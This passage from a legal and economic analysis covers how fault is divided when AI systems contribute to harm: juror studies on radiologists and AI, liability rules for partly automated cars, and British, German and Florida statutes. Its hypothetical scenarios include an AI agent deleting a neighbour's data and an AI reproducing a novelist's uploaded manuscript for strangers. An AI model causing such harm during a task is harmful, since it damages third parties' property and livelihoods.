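Radiologists can also be blamed more when an AI is involved. In a 2025 experiment with more than 1,300 participants, people considered a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan more culpable if an AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* adds that participants were less severe when they learned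 the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because ignoring a warning is easier to excuse when the system often raises false alarms.

In a follow-up study published in March 2026, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Their view of the radiologist's liability depended on how the AI fitted into the workflow, Penn State reports. One of the researchers, the law professor Brian Sheppard, told Radiology Business (*Medical malpractice and AI*) that hospitals could use such findings when deciding which workflow to impose. The hospital's choice would then affect how much a jury blames its doctor.

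These doctors are not moral crumple zones in Elish's sense, because they had real control. But if people blame a doctor for overruling an AI that was right, and might also blame her for following one that was wrong, she has good reason to choose what is safest for herself. If jurors think as these participants did, the safest choice will often be to agree with the AI.

### Fault that an AI cannot bear

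In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors want to blame the AI. Court records cannot show where that blame would go, because real verdict forms have no line for an AI. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four scenarios. One of the four was the case of the restaurant owner whose agent deleted his neighbour's data. Participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI. They then learned that an AI cannot legally bear fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

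Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. They did so most often where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the scenarios.

The paper illustrates the second step with a scenario about a novelist. He emails his unpublished book to an editor, who uploads it to an AI for feedback. The company trains its AI on users' uploads unless they opt out, the AI later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the novelist loses a $100,000 contract. Three participants all first assigned 10% of the fault to the novelist, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The table shows to whom they reassigned the AI's 15%, and what the novelist would recover if each defendant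 owed only its own share.

| Participant | Novelist | Company | Editor | Novelist recovers | If the editor cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the company. P099 scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally to total 100%. P033 raised the novelist's and editor's shares and reduced the company's, although the facts had not changed. Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of fault to the victim or the user "blame leakage".

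How common leakage is depends on the baseline. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, then both P099 and P033 leaked, as did 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If proportional scaling is the neutral result, then of those two only P033 leaked, and the overall figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The second figure excludes two answers that had given the AI all of the fault, because they had no other proportions to preserve.

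The 73% figure is meaningful only with a supporting argument, such as comparing the AI to an employee, whose employer answers for the employee's share, or to a product, whose maker answers for its defects. The researchers discuss both comparisons but commit to neither. Someone who rejects both will see nothing wrong with P099's answer. The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift fault towards users and victims, though it does not subtract the participants who shifted extra fault towards the company.

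The study has other limits. The 97 answers came from 74 people, all online workers with at least a bachelor's degree. They read a paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses and did not deliberate. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to produce particular divisions of fault, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real juries would blame an AI.

Unlike those in the study of distracted drivers, the participants considered how much control each party had. When they judged that one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% expected by chance. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues first had participants answer specific questions about each party's duty and ability. If so, a judge might reduce misplaced blame by asking a jury similar questions before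 it assigns percentages of fault.

Nguyen and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single, unintended harm. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some environmental harms. Under P033's division, a novelist whose editor had no money could then collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000.

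One objection is that jurors who knew about the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could revise them while a calculator showed the result. Few answers crossed a threshold that changed who would pay: 10 of 258 from participants who had learned about such a threshold, and 3 of 131 from those who had not. One participant raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the minimum needed to make it liable for everything, and justified the change by supposing that the company had promised to keep manuscripts safe, which the scenario did not mention.

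The results are reassuring but not conclusive. For ordinary joint and several liability, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, plus or minus about seven. Also, unlike real jurors, the participants did not meet the victim.

The proposal would solve only part of the problem. It would not help when fault shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers by the broader measure, because the court subtracts the victim's share before anyone pays. It could also make a company with 1% of the fault pay nearly the whole award. If the company is a bankrupt start-up and the user is a restaurant owner with savings, the user could have to pay the company's share instead. The editor would still be assigned 45% of the fault and might still have to reimburse the company.

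## How shared liability affects safety incentives

Courts divide a loss after a crash, but economists judge a liability rule by how it changes the choices engineers and drivers make beforehand. A division of blame that seems fair in one case may still give a carmaker no reason to make its next car safer.

### Two parties who can prevent a crash

The standard model has two parties, each of whom can spend something to make an accident less likely. For supervised driving, let x be what the developer spends on safety and y what it costs the driver to pay attention, counting effort as well as money. The chance of a crash, p(x,y), falls as either of them spends more, and L is the loss if it happens. Society's aim is to make this total as small as possible:

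x + y + p(x,y)L

A precaution is worth taking only if it reduces expected losses by more than it costs, so some precautions that would make crashes rarer are not worth taking.

John Prather Brown first proved how different rules perform in this model, in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives a simple example. An accident would cost 100, and care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2. The chance of an accident is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the victim does, 10% if only the injurer does and 6% if both do. The total cost of care and expected accident losses is lowest, at 11, when both take care.

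Suppose the injurer is the developer and the victim is a driver whose own car is damaged. The table shows what each would do.

| Rule | Developer | Driver | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No care | Care | 14 |
| Strict liability | Care | No care | 13 |
| Negligence | Care | Care | 11 |
| Strict liability with a contributory negligence defence | Care | Care | 11 |

With no liability, the driver bears every loss, so the developer has no reason to spend anything. She spends 2 because it cuts her expected loss from 15 to 12. Under strict liability, the developer spends 3 to cut its expected bill from 15 to 10, but the driver will get full compensation and has no financial reason to watch the road. (She has other reasons if she could be hurt, since money rarely makes up for a serious injury.)

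Under negligence, the developer pays nothing if it takes the care that the court requires, so it takes that care. The driver then bears her own losses, so she takes care too. Strict liability with a contributory negligence defence also leads both of them to take care. The driver gets compensation only if she was careful, and the developer must pay for a careful driver's losses, so it tries to make crashes rarer.

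Comparative fault also leads both parties to take care, whatever percentages a jury would assign. If everyone meets the standard of care, there is no fault to divide. The percentages affect behavior only if some people are negligent anyway, as supervisors of automation often are.

### A $50 camera

Suppose a camera that detects inattention costs $50 per car per year and halves the rate of crashes that cost a bystander $2 million, from 8 to 4 per 100,000 cars a year. The expected loss per car falls from $160 to $80 a year. The camera saves more than it costs, but whether the maker installs it depends on who pays for crashes.

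| Rule | Maker's expected bill without camera | With camera | Saving | Installs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker bears the full loss | $160.00 | $80.00 | $80.00 | Yes |
| Maker strictly liable for a fixed 33% | $52.80 | $26.40 | $26.40 | No |
| Maker owes 33%, but only if the camera is missing | $52.80 | $0 | $52.80 | Yes |
| Only the driver pays | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The *Benavides* jury gave Tesla a 33% share of liability. If the maker owes that share of the damages from every crash, it pays for the whole camera but gets only a third of the benefit. Its share would have to reach 62.5% for the camera to pay for itself from the maker's point of view. A share based on fault works better because installing the camera frees the maker from liability for all the crashes, including the four that the camera doesn't prevent.

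The margin is thin, though. If the maker expects juries to call the missing camera a defect in only two-thirds of cases, its expected saving drops to $35.20 and it leaves the camera out. That much doubt is realistic, given that two California juries found no defect in Tesla's cars. The prospect of punitive damages could still lead the maker to include the camera.

A rule based on fault also encourages only those precautions that a court can assess. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which nobody can establish afterwards. A similar example for a carmaker might be how many months of testing the software needed. A maker that bears the full loss has reason to look for every worthwhile precaution, whether or not a court would have thought of it.

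### When the driver is always at fault

Suppose the law requires the driver to watch the road without a lapse, which people cannot do for long. She will be at fault in nearly every crash. Each crash costs her money, so she still has a reason to do what she can, but she can do little more than she already does.

If making the driver pay the whole loss instead of 67% cut the crash rate from 8 to 7.5 per 100,000, it would save $10 per car a year, compared with $80 for the camera. Making the driver pay everything would also remove whatever incentive the maker had to install the camera.

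The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. If one party could prevent a $100 loss by spending $10 and the other by spending $20, the first should bear it. For a driver's lapses of attention, that party is probably the maker, because it can install a camera for $50, while drivers can't become perfectly vigilant at any price. For drunk driving, it is the driver, who can take a taxi.

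The cheapest cost avoider may not be the person with the last chance to prevent the crash. In *Benavides*, it may have been Tesla. Shavell warns that the concept can mislead when both parties should take some care, as they usually should in supervised driving. If the manufacturer bore the whole loss, a careless driver would pay nothing.

### How much people use the system

A driver who faces heavy liability can also use the automation less. Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it, which he calls their level of activity. Negligence rules mostly control care, because courts rarely ask whether a trip was worth making.

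In another of his examples, each outing costs 3 in care and still causes expected accident losses of 10. The first outing is worth 40 to the person, the second 20 and the third 9. Society is better off if the person stops at two, because the third costs 13 in total, more than it is worth. But under a negligence rule, a careful person doesn't pay for accidents, so the third outing costs them only 3 and they take it. Under strict liability, they would also have to pay for the accident losses, so they would skip the third outing.

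For partial automation, the level of activity means how many miles people drive with the system on, and on which roads. A driver who pays for crashes has a reason to switch the system off on a road like Card Sound Road, and a maker who pays has a reason to block it there. No ordinary liability rule gives everyone the right incentive, because each party must bear the loss to choose the right level of activity, and compensation only shifts the loss from one party to another.

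### Drivers who cannot pay

Liability has little effect on people who cannot pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a driver's insurance and savings total $100,000, a $2 million crash costs her no more than a $100,000 one. With a 1 in 12,500 chance of a $2 million crash each year, her expected bill is $8 a year instead of $160, and a larger award would not change it.

Joint and several liability makes the maker pay the unpaid part of the damages. If the maker is strictly liable and has to cover the remaining $1.9 million, the camera saves it $76 a year, so the maker installs it, even if juries still assign the maker only 33% of the fault.

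According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favor this rule where one party can easily monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with subcontractors. They tend to prefer separate shares where the parties act independently. A carmaker that can watch the driver through a camera and lock her out of the system looks more like the main contractor. The first rule can make a company overcautious if the company contributed very little to the harm.

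Some evidence suggests that limiting joint and several liability saves lives. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) used every American death certificate from 1981 to 2004 to compare accidental death rates before and after states limited the rule. Death rates fell after the reforms, mostly among young children and the elderly, and the effect grew with time. The paper found no significant effect two years before a reform, which makes it less likely that death rates in those states were already following a different trend.

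One possible explanation is that victims sued only the richest defendant under the old rule. After the reform, they had to sue every defendant to collect the full amount, so the smaller defendants had more reason to be careful.

An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd found no significant effect. Carvell and colleagues say their result differs mainly because they excluded drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits, and allowed for separate trends in each state. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a study of hospital records with a result similar to theirs, in which limits on joint and several liability reduced preventable complications.

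None of this settles the question for supervised driving. Carvell and colleagues excluded car deaths because many other state laws affect them. They also show, in theory, that limiting the rule leaves too little incentive for care when the parties' precautions are substitutes, meaning that one party's care makes the other's less useful. The precautions of a car and its supervisor are often substitutes, as in San Antonio, where either could probably have prevented the death.

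### When the price undoes the rule

The maker and driver can sometimes bargain around the legal division of liability. Under the earlier rule, where the maker owes 33% of the cost of every crash and the driver owes 67%, the camera saves the maker $26.40 a year and the driver $53.60. If the driver knows this and can pay what she owes, she will pay another $50 a year for a car with the camera. The maker then installs it, even though the maker's own saving is too small to justify the cost.

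Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, describe a related finding for ordinary products, called the "irrelevance result". If consumers judge the risk correctly, they buy the right quantity of a product whether the law puts the loss on them or on the maker.

Buyers of partial automation may well misjudge the risk. A driver who thinks crashes are a quarter as likely as they really are will value the camera at $13.40. Adding the maker's saving brings the total to $39.80, which is less than the camera costs. Marketing that makes the car seem safer than it is can therefore reduce demand for the company's own safety equipment.

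Bystanders are a further problem because they have no part in the sale. The courier would benefit from the camera but has no way to pay the maker for it. He has to rely on fear of liability to make the driver want the camera, and a driver with only $100,000 would value it at $4 a year.

Contracts between companies have similar limits. A developer and a deployer who both understand the risk can agree that one will reimburse the other, which may put the cost on whichever can reduce the risk more cheaply. But they cannot sign away the courier's claim, and if the company that promised reimbursement goes bankrupt, the other may have to pay.

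### Making the manufacturer pay for what remains

Guerra, Parisi and Pi designed a rule called manufacturer residual liability for machines that still have a human operator. A negligent operator pays for the accident, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If both were negligent, the court can divide the loss between them. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show a defect.

One model adds the maker's research spending, r, to the usual accident model. A company pays for an improvement only once and it then works on every trip, whereas a driver has to be attentive each time. The model also assumes that better machines make human care less useful. The expected loss is (wz/r)p(x,y)L, where x and y are the care taken by the operator and the victim, and w and z are their respective activity levels.

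If courts set the standard of care correctly, operators and victims meet it to avoid paying for accidents. The maker then expects to pay for every remaining accident, so it keeps investing in research until another dollar spent would save less than a dollar in losses. The machine's price includes the maker's expected liability, so safer machines cost less and buyers do not need to know which machine is safer.

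If careful operators pay nothing for accidents, they would use the machines too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge per mile or per operation to cover the liability that use creates. They argue that this works better than making operators pay for accidents that happen despite their care, because manufacturers can easily measure use, while operators can't easily judge software quality and reward manufacturers for it.

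The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as negligence. In the model, the maker pays nothing if the operator or the victim was negligent, however poor the machine was. In theory this does no harm, because nobody is negligent when the standard is set correctly. But if no operator could meet the standard, the maker would almost never pay.

The rule could even discourage makers from installing the camera. Suppose there are eight crashes without the camera, and the driver was inattentive in seven of them. The maker pays only for the other crash, which costs it $20 per car. With the camera there are only four crashes, but in two of them the driver was watching as well as anyone could. The maker now pays $40 per car, although the number of crashes has halved. To avoid this, courts would have to treat the lapses that most people have as normal and find drivers negligent only for conduct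 such as watching a television show or driving drunk.

Guerra and colleagues also expect makers to install recorders to prove operators' negligence, which would help courts identify careless operators. But a maker could then benefit from a camera that records inattention even if the camera does little to correct it.

No country uses the proposed liability rule, so its effects remain theoretical. The analysis also leaves out buyers who dislike risk and markets without much competition. The rule would not replace ordinary product liability for every failure, and it excludes mechanical faults such as broken brakes.

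### Paying the state

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) makes a different proposal for a future in which nearly all cars drive themselves. In its example, two such cars crash and each owner loses $25,000, for a total loss of $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each ends up $25,000 worse off, the same as if there were no liability.

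Suppose one owner could spend $1,000 on a safer car and reduce expected crashes by 0.025. Society would save $1,250, but the owner would save only $625, because the other car's owner bears half the loss. The owner would therefore not buy the safer car. Making the manufacturers strictly liable to the other car's owner would not help. They would recover the cost through a per-mile charge, and each owner would still face only half the loss.

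Shavell proposes that each owner, or each manufacturer, pay the state for the damage to the other car. The owner then bears $25,000 in personal losses and another $25,000 in liability, paid directly or through the manufacturer's charges. This makes the safer car worth buying and also gives the owner the right incentive to limit mileage.

Victims would receive no compensation through this system and would need their own insurance. Guerra and colleagues point out that victims would also have less reason to sue. Worse, the two owners in the example could save $50,000 between them by hiding the crash. Shavell replies that automated cars will record their crashes electronically and that the state can require the data. That may be right for fully automated cars, but the missing data from San Antonio show that recorders can fail.

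Shavell's result is also less relevant when a car hits a pedestrian. The two sides' payments do not cancel out, because nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian. He accepts that ordinary strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well in such cases. His proposed rule could in principle cover partly automated cars, but the case for changing the law is weaker for a crash like the courier's.

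### Drivers who relax around safer cars

Neither proposal examines how people adjust to machines that keep improving. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) simulates a road shared by human drivers and fully automated cars. The manufacturer chooses the quality of its sensors, and the human drivers then decide how careful to be.

As automated cars spread to about 70% of traffic, the manufacturer made them more careful, and human drivers became less careful around them but not around other humans. Total crashes still fell because the improvement in the cars outweighed the decline in human driving.

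That result depended on how heavily the manufacturer weighed crash losses against sensor costs. In the main simulation, crash losses had twice the weight of sensor costs. When Di and colleagues instead gave sensor costs about four times the weight of crash losses, the roads became more dangerous as automated cars spread, until those cars made up about 40% of traffic. In practice, liability would be one of the main factors determining these weights.

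The simulation excludes Level 2 and Level 3 cars by design. Its human drivers are in other vehicles, and they take less care because they benefit from doing so. A supervisor's attention may drift even when she is trying to watch, so increasing her liability may have less effect than the model predicts. Her lapses may also matter more than those of other drivers, because she is the backup for the automated car itself.

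### Does liability delay safer cars?

Carmakers often argue, as Tesla has in its appeal, that heavy liability will slow the adoption of life-saving technology. Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) calls manufacturers' fears about liability one of the greatest obstacles to deploying autonomous vehicles faster.

Holding makers liable can discourage drivers from switching to safer cars, even if makers pay only for harm that their cars cause. Suppose ordinary cars have 14 crashes per 100,000 cars a year, automated cars have 8, and each crash causes $2 million in harm. Each automated car then saves society $120 a year. If the maker pays for all its cars' crashes and passes the expense on to buyers, each car costs $160 more a year. A driver with only $100,000 to lose saves just $14 a year in expected liability by giving up her ordinary car. Unless she values automation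 at $146 a year or more, she will keep the more dangerous car.

In this example, drivers of ordinary cars pay for too little of the harm they cause. Requiring them to carry more insurance would correct this without reducing the maker's incentive to improve its cars. A subsidy for safety equipment could also help, since cheaper sensors led to better automated cars and fewer crashes in the simulation by Di and colleagues. Reducing the maker's liability would also make automated cars cheaper, but it would give the maker less reason to install the camera.

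There seems to be no direct test of how much liability has delayed automated driving. The harm from any delay also depends on whether the technology is safer than what people would otherwise use. That is doubtful for partial automation, as the crash rates described earlier suggest. If a maker holds back such a system to avoid paying for its crashes, the delay may not cause any additional deaths.

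## Statutes that move responsibility from the driver to the company

A legislature can decide in advance how far a driver is entitled to rely on her car, instead of leaving a jury to decide after a crash. It can do this by making a company responsible for the driving whenever an approved system is in control. The company then knows its responsibilities before it sells the car, and the person in the driver's seat knows when she may look away from the road.

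A law that moves responsibility from the driver to the company has to specify when responsibility passes to the company, how much warning the driver gets before she must drive again, and when responsibility returns to her. The last is the hardest to set, because someone who has been reading for half an hour does not know what is around her car when the alert sounds.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

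Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out the most detailed scheme. A government minister may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally, in specified places and conditions, without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". That wording excludes every Level 2 car. If an authorised car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

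Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to meet the test. The entity will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good financial standing, which reduces the risk that it will be unable to pay.

The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system is on. Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity does not extend to her own condition, so she still may not be drunk, and it does not cover someone who tampers with the car to make the system work where it should not. Wang, the Chinese driver who slept in the passenger seat, would not have qualified even in an authorised car, because he was in no position to take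 control.

When the system needs the user to drive, it issues a transition demand, which gives her a set time to take over. The Act requires the minister to make rules ensuring that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control, but it does not specify a number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the transition period and cope safely if she never responds.

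The driver's immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out. After that she is responsible for the driving, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not taking over. If she does take over and the car's earlier driving then leads to an offence, the Act says she is not guilty as long as she has driven since then as carefully as a competent driver would. This protects a driver whose car hands back control when a crash is already unavoidable.

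The burden of proof is less favourable to her. She must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. If she relies instead on the car's failure to cope, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. She will probably need the car's data in either case.

A car with nobody ready to drive needs a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The operator may be a taxi company that did not develop the software, so the Act can give the developer and the operator separate duties. Using such a car without a licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

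Most of this is not yet in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). But the minister cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation in June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, and until then no driver in Britain can claim the immunity.

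### Who pays the victim

Britain deals with compensation separately from immunity from prosecution, in an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas explain in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability* that this Act concentrates on insurance, while German law concentrates on the driver and the keeper of the car.

Under the 2018 Act, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The courier would not have to find a flaw in the software, because the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts, would argue over the design.

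However, the manufacturer bears the cost only if the insurer tries to recover it. If proving a defect would cost £200,000 and the claim is worth £100,000, a sensible insurer will absorb the loss and raise premiums. It has more reason to sue once it has paid 50 similar claims.

Germany also protects victims well, because a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable. Since 2017, the Road Traffic Act has let a driver using a Level 3 system take her attention off the road. She must take over without delay when the system signals her to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive as intended. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds she has. Amendments in 2021 allowed Level 4 vehicles to drive in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can shut the system down remotely.

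These rules leave much of the cost with the car's owner. Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, find that several barriers make it harder to transfer that cost to other parties. Who bears the final cost may not matter to a victim, but it matters to a manufacturer deciding whether to fit a better sensor.

Since 1 July 2026, California police who see a driverless car commit a traffic violation, such as making an illegal U-turn or passing a stopped school bus, have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer or operator, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. The state considers these notices when it makes decisions about the company's permit. Companies must also provide an emergency hotline and be able to move their cars out of an area within two minutes of a police request. The threat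 to a permit could influence a company more than a traffic fine would, but a notice does not determine who compensates an injured person.

### What Mercedes-Benz promised

A company can also accept responsibility voluntarily. In March 2022, executives at Mercedes-Benz told the magazine Road & Track that the company would take legal responsibility for what its cars did under Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026) compares that promise with the American subscription terms of March 2024. In those terms, Mercedes-Benz designated the customer a "fallback-ready user", sought to limit its liability for negligence and defective products, and required the customer's insurance to pay first.

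Even Mercedes's public promise was narrower than it sounded. It covered faults in the technology but not a driver's failure to take over after a ten-second warning, according to *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 2023 that the law already made Mercedes liable for defects. The subscription terms could not bind an injured pedestrian who had never agreed to them, but she would still have had to prove her case.

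The promise now matters little for new cars, because Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from the facelifted S-Class. InsideEVs reports that the system cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather. Mercedes cited the US regulatory environment and the value to customers, according to WardsAuto. Greenberg Traurig attributes some carmakers' retreat from Level 3 to fear of liability. That fear may be part of the explanation, but a feature limited to slow daytime traffic could have been hard to sell anyway.

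The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, drives on city streets as well as highways, but the driver must supervise it. BMW has made a similar move. S&P Global Mobility (2026) refers to BMW's "former" Level 3 system and describes a hands-off successor that works at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost. In both cases the new system does more of the driving, but the customer is again responsible for supervising it.

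Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, accepts responsibility as the legal operator of its cars. The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that states should require every company to do the same before granting a permit for driverless cars. One objection is that small companies might be unable to buy insurance. Changing Lanes replies that insurers can price a known responsibility more easily than the chance of another verdict like *Benavides*. That is plausible for ordinary damages, but the rule alone would not prevent a large punitive award.

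### Widen and Koopman's awkward middle

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want statutes to cover supervised driving as well. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023), they distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional driving, and propose rules for when responsibility passes between the machine and the human. The "awkward middle" is driving that the two share.

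*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) describes a rule that would treat the software as a "computer driver" that must be as careful as an attentive, unimpaired person, and would make the manufacturer liable for that driver's negligence. If the car ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would only have to show that a careful driver would have stopped. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, she would not need an expert to propose a better design.

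Under the approach Koopman described in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, the computer would have the duty of care while it was steering. The duty could return to the driver if the computer asked her to take over or if she ignored warnings to pay attention, but in both cases she would first get ten seconds to regain control. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) contains a model statute that would bar a court from assigning her any comparative fault for a specified part of the take-over period.

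Two further rules on supervision require the car to have effective driver monitoring and the person to intervene when she can reasonably be expected to know that she should. These rules could be hard to reconcile. In San Antonio, the second alert came only eight seconds before the crash. If the Ford's driver looked up after the first alert, the ten seconds he had from the second alert had not run out, and Ford would have been responsible for the driving. But the Honda had been in plain view for longer than that, so a court could find that he should have known to brake.

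Any fixed period will also be wrong for some drivers, because take-over times vary widely. Ten seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers, and it would excuse an alert driver who saw the danger at once and did nothing, unless the duty to intervene overrode it. A manufacturer might also program its cars to issue take-over requests at the slightest doubt, so that the period starts earlier. A regulator could limit this by counting needless requests. Replacing the fixed period with whatever was reasonable in each case would bring back the uncertainty that the proposal is meant to remove.

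A more general objection is that legislatures should wait. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposed two bills that would have assigned liability for both defects and negligent driving by automated cars. It argued that courts could adapt existing law case by case and that there was no evidence the law was inadequate. Widen and Koopman reply that case-by-case adaptation would take years and produce inconsistent results. Cases involving partial automation partly support them, since several ended in confidential settlements without any ruling on fault.

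### Florida's attempt to protect manufacturers

Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), introduced by Senator Tom Leek, would have moved responsibility in the opposite direction. It covered systems from Level 2 upwards and protected their makers from claims over design, warnings and performance. To get past that protection, a victim would have needed clear and convincing evidence of one of four things:

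- a known manufacturing defect in the hardware
- a breach of a federal safety standard for such systems
- use outside the operational design domain, but not in a Level 1 or 2 car
- fraud or intentional concealment of a known, dangerous defect

Florida normally requires such a high standard of proof only for punitive damages. The exception for federal standards might also have helped few victims. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that the federal standards did not cover the safety of computer drivers.

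If the bill had been law at the time of the Key Largo crash, the plaintiffs could not have based a claim on Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on Card Sound Road, because the car was Level 2. Their arguments about the driver monitoring and warnings would also have failed. Tesla would have owed nothing, instead of $243 million, unless the plaintiffs could prove fraud or concealment. The bill's stated aims were innovation and reasonable certainty about liability, and manufacturers have a fair complaint about uncertainty. But this version would have achieved certainty mainly by leaving victims to collect from drivers, many of whom cannot pay.

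The bill died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026. Leek can file it again next session, and he is tentatively in line to lead the Senate after the 2030 elections, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026).

### Eight seconds

Suppose the woman from the earlier example is reading in a Level 3 car at 60 mph, on a road where the system is allowed to drive. The system signals her to take over. She does not respond, and eight seconds later the car hits the courier.

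| Rule | The woman | Compensation for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, if she has ten seconds to take over | Immune from prosecution for the car's driving | Her insurer pays and may pursue the manufacturer |
| Britain, if she has five seconds | Can be prosecuted, unless the car failed to cope safely with her silence | The insurer still pays |
| Germany | At fault if eight seconds was an undue delay | The keeper is strictly liable |
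| Widen and Koopman's ten-second rule | No share of the fault | The manufacturer pays if an attentive human driver would have avoided the crash |
| SB 1616 | A jury could find her negligent | The manufacturer pays only if an exception applies |
| Ordinary American law | A jury could find her negligent | The courier must prove negligence or a defect |

In Britain and Germany, the victim is compensated whether or not the supervisor was too slow, so her eight-second delay mainly affects her own position and any later claim between the companies. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, whether she can bear any of the loss depends on the length of that delay, and she could have been at fault if she had stayed silent for 12 seconds.

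The car's behavior during those seconds also matters. If it had braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment it signalled for help, it would have slowed from 60 mph to about 24 mph by the time of the crash. A car that held its speed for all eight seconds depended on her response. In Britain, holding its speed would be good evidence that the car had not kept driving safely while it waited.

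American drivers' criminal liability is less certain. Widen and Koopman warned in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) that a court could hold a Level 3 driver responsible even while the system was on, whatever the manufacturer intended. They noted that a European standard gives drivers ten seconds to take over, but that no American state had adopted it.

If her car were Level 2, none of these transfer rules except Widen and Koopman's would usually protect her. The eight seconds would count as time when she should have been watching. There is good reason not to give Level 2 drivers full immunity, since they might stop watching altogether, but a court should still consider the car's design when it divides the loss.

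Manufacturers can also avoid the rules for driverless cars by classifying a system as Level 2. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, calls this the "Level 2 loophole" and proposes regulating the most capable Level 2 systems in the same way as driverless cars. Otherwise, a manufacturer can automate almost all of the driving and still leave its customers responsible when the system fails.

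## Who answers for an AI agent under existing law

No statute like Britain's specifies when the user of an AI agent may stop watching it. If an agent causes harm, a court has to apply general rules on negligence, defective products and contracts. Those rules are easier to apply to a car, because a crash usually injures someone, and the law protects people better against physical injury than against financial loss. The harm caused by an agent working in an office is mostly destroyed data and lost money.

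### Nine seconds

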